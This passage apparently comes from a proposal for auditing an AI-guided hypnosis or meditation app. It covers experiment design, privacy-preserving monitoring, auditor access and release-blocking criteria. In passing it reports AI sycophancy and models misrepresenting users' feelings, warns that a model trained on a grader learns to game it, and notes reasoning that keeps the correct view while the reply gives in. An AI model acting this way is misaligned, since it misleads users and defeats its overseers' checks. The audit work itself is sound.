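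Even the large experiment would miss commercially important effects. If an offer inside a session raised subscription renewals from 5% to 6%, researchers would need about 8,150 people in each of two groups for the same chance of detecting the increase. A company with a million users may already have run that comparison, so the auditors should ask for its results.

Researchers should also measure suggestibility, on a different day so that one test doesn't influence the other. *Best Practice Recommendations for Conducting and Reporting Controlled Trials in Clinical Hypnosis* (Kekecs, Moss and colleagues, 2024) recommends using well-validated scales, preferably ones that record both behaviour and experience, and including people from the full range of suggestibility. Each group of 784 would contain only about 80 to 120 highly suggestible people. Analysing them separately would miss all but large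 effects, so the researchers should analyse how influence changes with suggestibility across the whole range.

A follow-up a week later would show whether the message still affected people's preferences. Some participants won't return. In the hypnosis-label experiment by Kekecs and colleagues, eight of the 46 participants missed their second session. At that rate, the audit would need to recruit about 3,800 people to finish with 3,136.

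The human guides are a practical difficulty because they would have to talk to 1,568 people for about 520 hours in total. Recordings would reduce this work, but then only the AI could respond to listeners. Participants would also know which kind of guide they had, so any difference in results could come from the label or from what the guide did. A second experiment could separate these effects by varying the label and the actual guide independently, as Kekecs and colleagues did with the name "hypnosis" and the procedure, but it would have to deceive some participants.

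For ethical reasons, the message shouldn't concern health, politics, the participant's past or their own money, and people with a history of psychosis or severe dissociation shouldn't take part. Researchers should tell participants at the start that they will withhold one detail until the end. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed people with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz. In this experiment, a full debriefing on the first day would spoil the follow-up. Waiting a week is acceptable for something as minor as a notebook, provided that people who drop out also receive the explanation.

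These limits also affect what the experiment can prove. A session that sways a choice of notebook may have no effect on a decision to stop taking a medicine. Results from one country may not apply in another, since Akbulut and colleagues found that Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. If the experiment finds no interaction, the company should report the margin of error, about 0.14 standard deviations either way, and not claim that its guide has no special influence.

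### Monitoring after release

Some harms will appear only in ordinary use. The company should track users' answers to the app's private questions about distress, detachment and difficulty functioning, and follow up with people who quit partway through a session. Staff should sort complaints by type and, if the user agrees, read the session transcript. Several sessions in one night or repeated failed attempts to cancel are good reasons to ask whether a person can manage without the app.

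The content tests should be run again after every change to the model, its instructions, the templates or the voice. In *FIGS*, repeating the test moved sycophancy rates by 3 to 5 percentage points, so a difference between one run before an update and one after it could be due to chance. The auditors should keep some of their simulated users secret. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their grader would learn to score well instead of behaving better, and a company could likewise tune its product to pass a published audit without making it behave better.

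An update that passes should go first to a small, randomly chosen group of users. If 3% of people reported difficulty functioning with the old version and 4% with the new one, the company would need about 5,300 answers from users of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A large app could collect these quickly, but a small one might never have enough and would have to rely more on content tests and on reading individual complaints.

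Monitoring sessions puts users' privacy at risk. Transcripts may reveal their fears, illnesses and family conflicts, and deleting names won't always hide who is speaking. Auditors can avoid most of this risk by working mainly with simulated sessions. Software on the phone could score real sessions and send back only counts, such as how many lacked a de-induction. People should read real transcripts only with the user's permission, on a system that doesn't allow copying, and delete them after a fixed period. Users who give permission may not be typical, and software small enough to run on a phone may miss more failures. The company would therefore know less about rare failures, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for not collecting transcripts of a million people's private sessions.

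### Who should audit, and with what access

The company should run the tests first, but outside auditors should decide whether it has passed. The auditors need expertise in clinical hypnosis, memory, software and privacy. If the company chooses and pays them, they have a reason to be lenient, so a regulator or an industry fund should appoint them.

Auditors need to test the finished product, because the same model can behave differently under different instructions. In *FIGS*, an instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64% to 7%. It also raised the share of conversations in which the model ignored or misrepresented users' feelings from 5.5% to 42%, which would be a serious fault in a meditation guide. Testing the underlying model alone would not reveal either change. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the private instructions in commercial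 chatbots, and outside researchers auditing a session app would have the same problem.

Auditors should have access to the product's hidden instructions, templates, saved summaries, sensor inputs and a record of every version. They also need enough accounts to generate thousands of sessions, as well as complaints, sponsorship contracts and the results of the company's own sales experiments. The model's written reasoning would help too. Tang and colleagues analysed replies in which a model gave in and found that its reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of them.

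### Results that should block release

No research establishes where the limits should be, so the rules in this table are judgements.

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The guide continues after "stop", or a session that needs a de-induction ends without one | One confirmed case blocks release |
| A session contains sales or political content | One confirmed case blocks release |
| The guide asks a leading question about the user's past | Release waits until the company fixes the cause and 3,000 new sessions contain no such question |
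| The guide makes harmless suggestions outside the agreed goal | Release waits if this happens in more than 1% of sessions |
| A session increases the influence of an unrelated message | The company may release the product, but must publish the result and keep offers away from sessions |
| Reports of harm rise after an update, or the session may explain a serious event | The company restores the previous version while it investigates |

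One case in 3,000 can justify blocking a release, because at a million sessions a day the same rate would produce about 330 cases daily. Two people should confirm each case, since AI graders raise false alarms.

The full audit would be excessive for a small company that sells fixed recordings. A qualified person can listen to each recording once, and the company can then collect complaints. Companies also don't need to repeat the large experiment for every product. Several could pay for one study of a common type of session and repeat it when AI guides become substantially more capable.
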